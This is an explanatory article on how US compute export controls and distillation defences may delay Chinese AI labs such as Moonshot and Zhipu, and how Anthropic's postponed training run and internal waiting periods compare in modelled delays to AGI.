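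Since November 19, 2026, the United States has required licences for overseas data centres that supply large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites a person familiar with Moonshot, who says the company expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas access. The person also says that Chinese data centres couldn't make up the shortfall and that Kimi K4 might not appear until around the middle of 2027.

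These predictions come from an anonymous source and concern a complete cut-off, which hasn't happened. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some existing providers have until February 17, 2027, to get permission to continue. It also quotes the consultant Paul Triolo, who says companies differ in how much they depend on overseas chips. Zhipu and DeepSeek, for instance, have been working with Huawei on Chinese-made systems.

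The constraint can change during a single project, as it did at Zhipu, also known as Z.AI. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source told The Business Times that the delay was partly due to American companies' better defences against distillation, which deprived Zhipu of training data, and that the new limits on compute could now push the release into 2027. Zhipu has since released GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model, and says a new design lets it perform as well as models three or four times that size. The design may have made up for some of the missing compute, though the comparison is Zhipu's own.

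A large loss of compute can delay a developer less than people expect, because each step up in ability takes several times more compute. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes this point about American companies that might give up compute to slow down. At recent growth rates, a developer that lost half its compute would fall about three and a half months behind, and one that lost nine-tenths would fall a year behind. Both figures assume the developer's compute then grows as fast as before. Export controls that also slowed that growth would put the developer further behind every year.

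Chinese developers also get many of their ideas, and some of their data, by following American companies. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow so closely. The first company to build AGI will have nobody to follow, so it is more likely than Moonshot to have enough chips before it has the ideas it needs.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

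On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks while continuing smaller-scale research. The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's plans a step in the right direction but thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown.

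Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own AI research. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the AI Futures Project's latest model to estimate the effect of applying such waits to AI companies generally. In the model, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delays it by 126 days.

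| Measure | Length | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic postpones one training run | At least 42 days | 2–3 days |
| Companies wait before using new models for research | 14 days | 37 days |
| Companies wait before using new models for research | 60 days | 126 days |

The waits probably delay AGI by more than their own length, because they apply to every new model and each one slows the research that leads to the next. This effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. On these estimates, the date of AGI depends more on how soon AI can help with research than on when one company starts one training run.

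The comparison isn't exact, because the estimates concern different milestones and one measure affects only Anthropic. The estimates also rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling, which had made the recent speed-up at Anthropic look very unlikely. They don't show that compute is plentiful, either. Anthropic still has its chips during the six weeks and can presumably use them for experiments, whereas Moonshot would lose access to the chips it rents.
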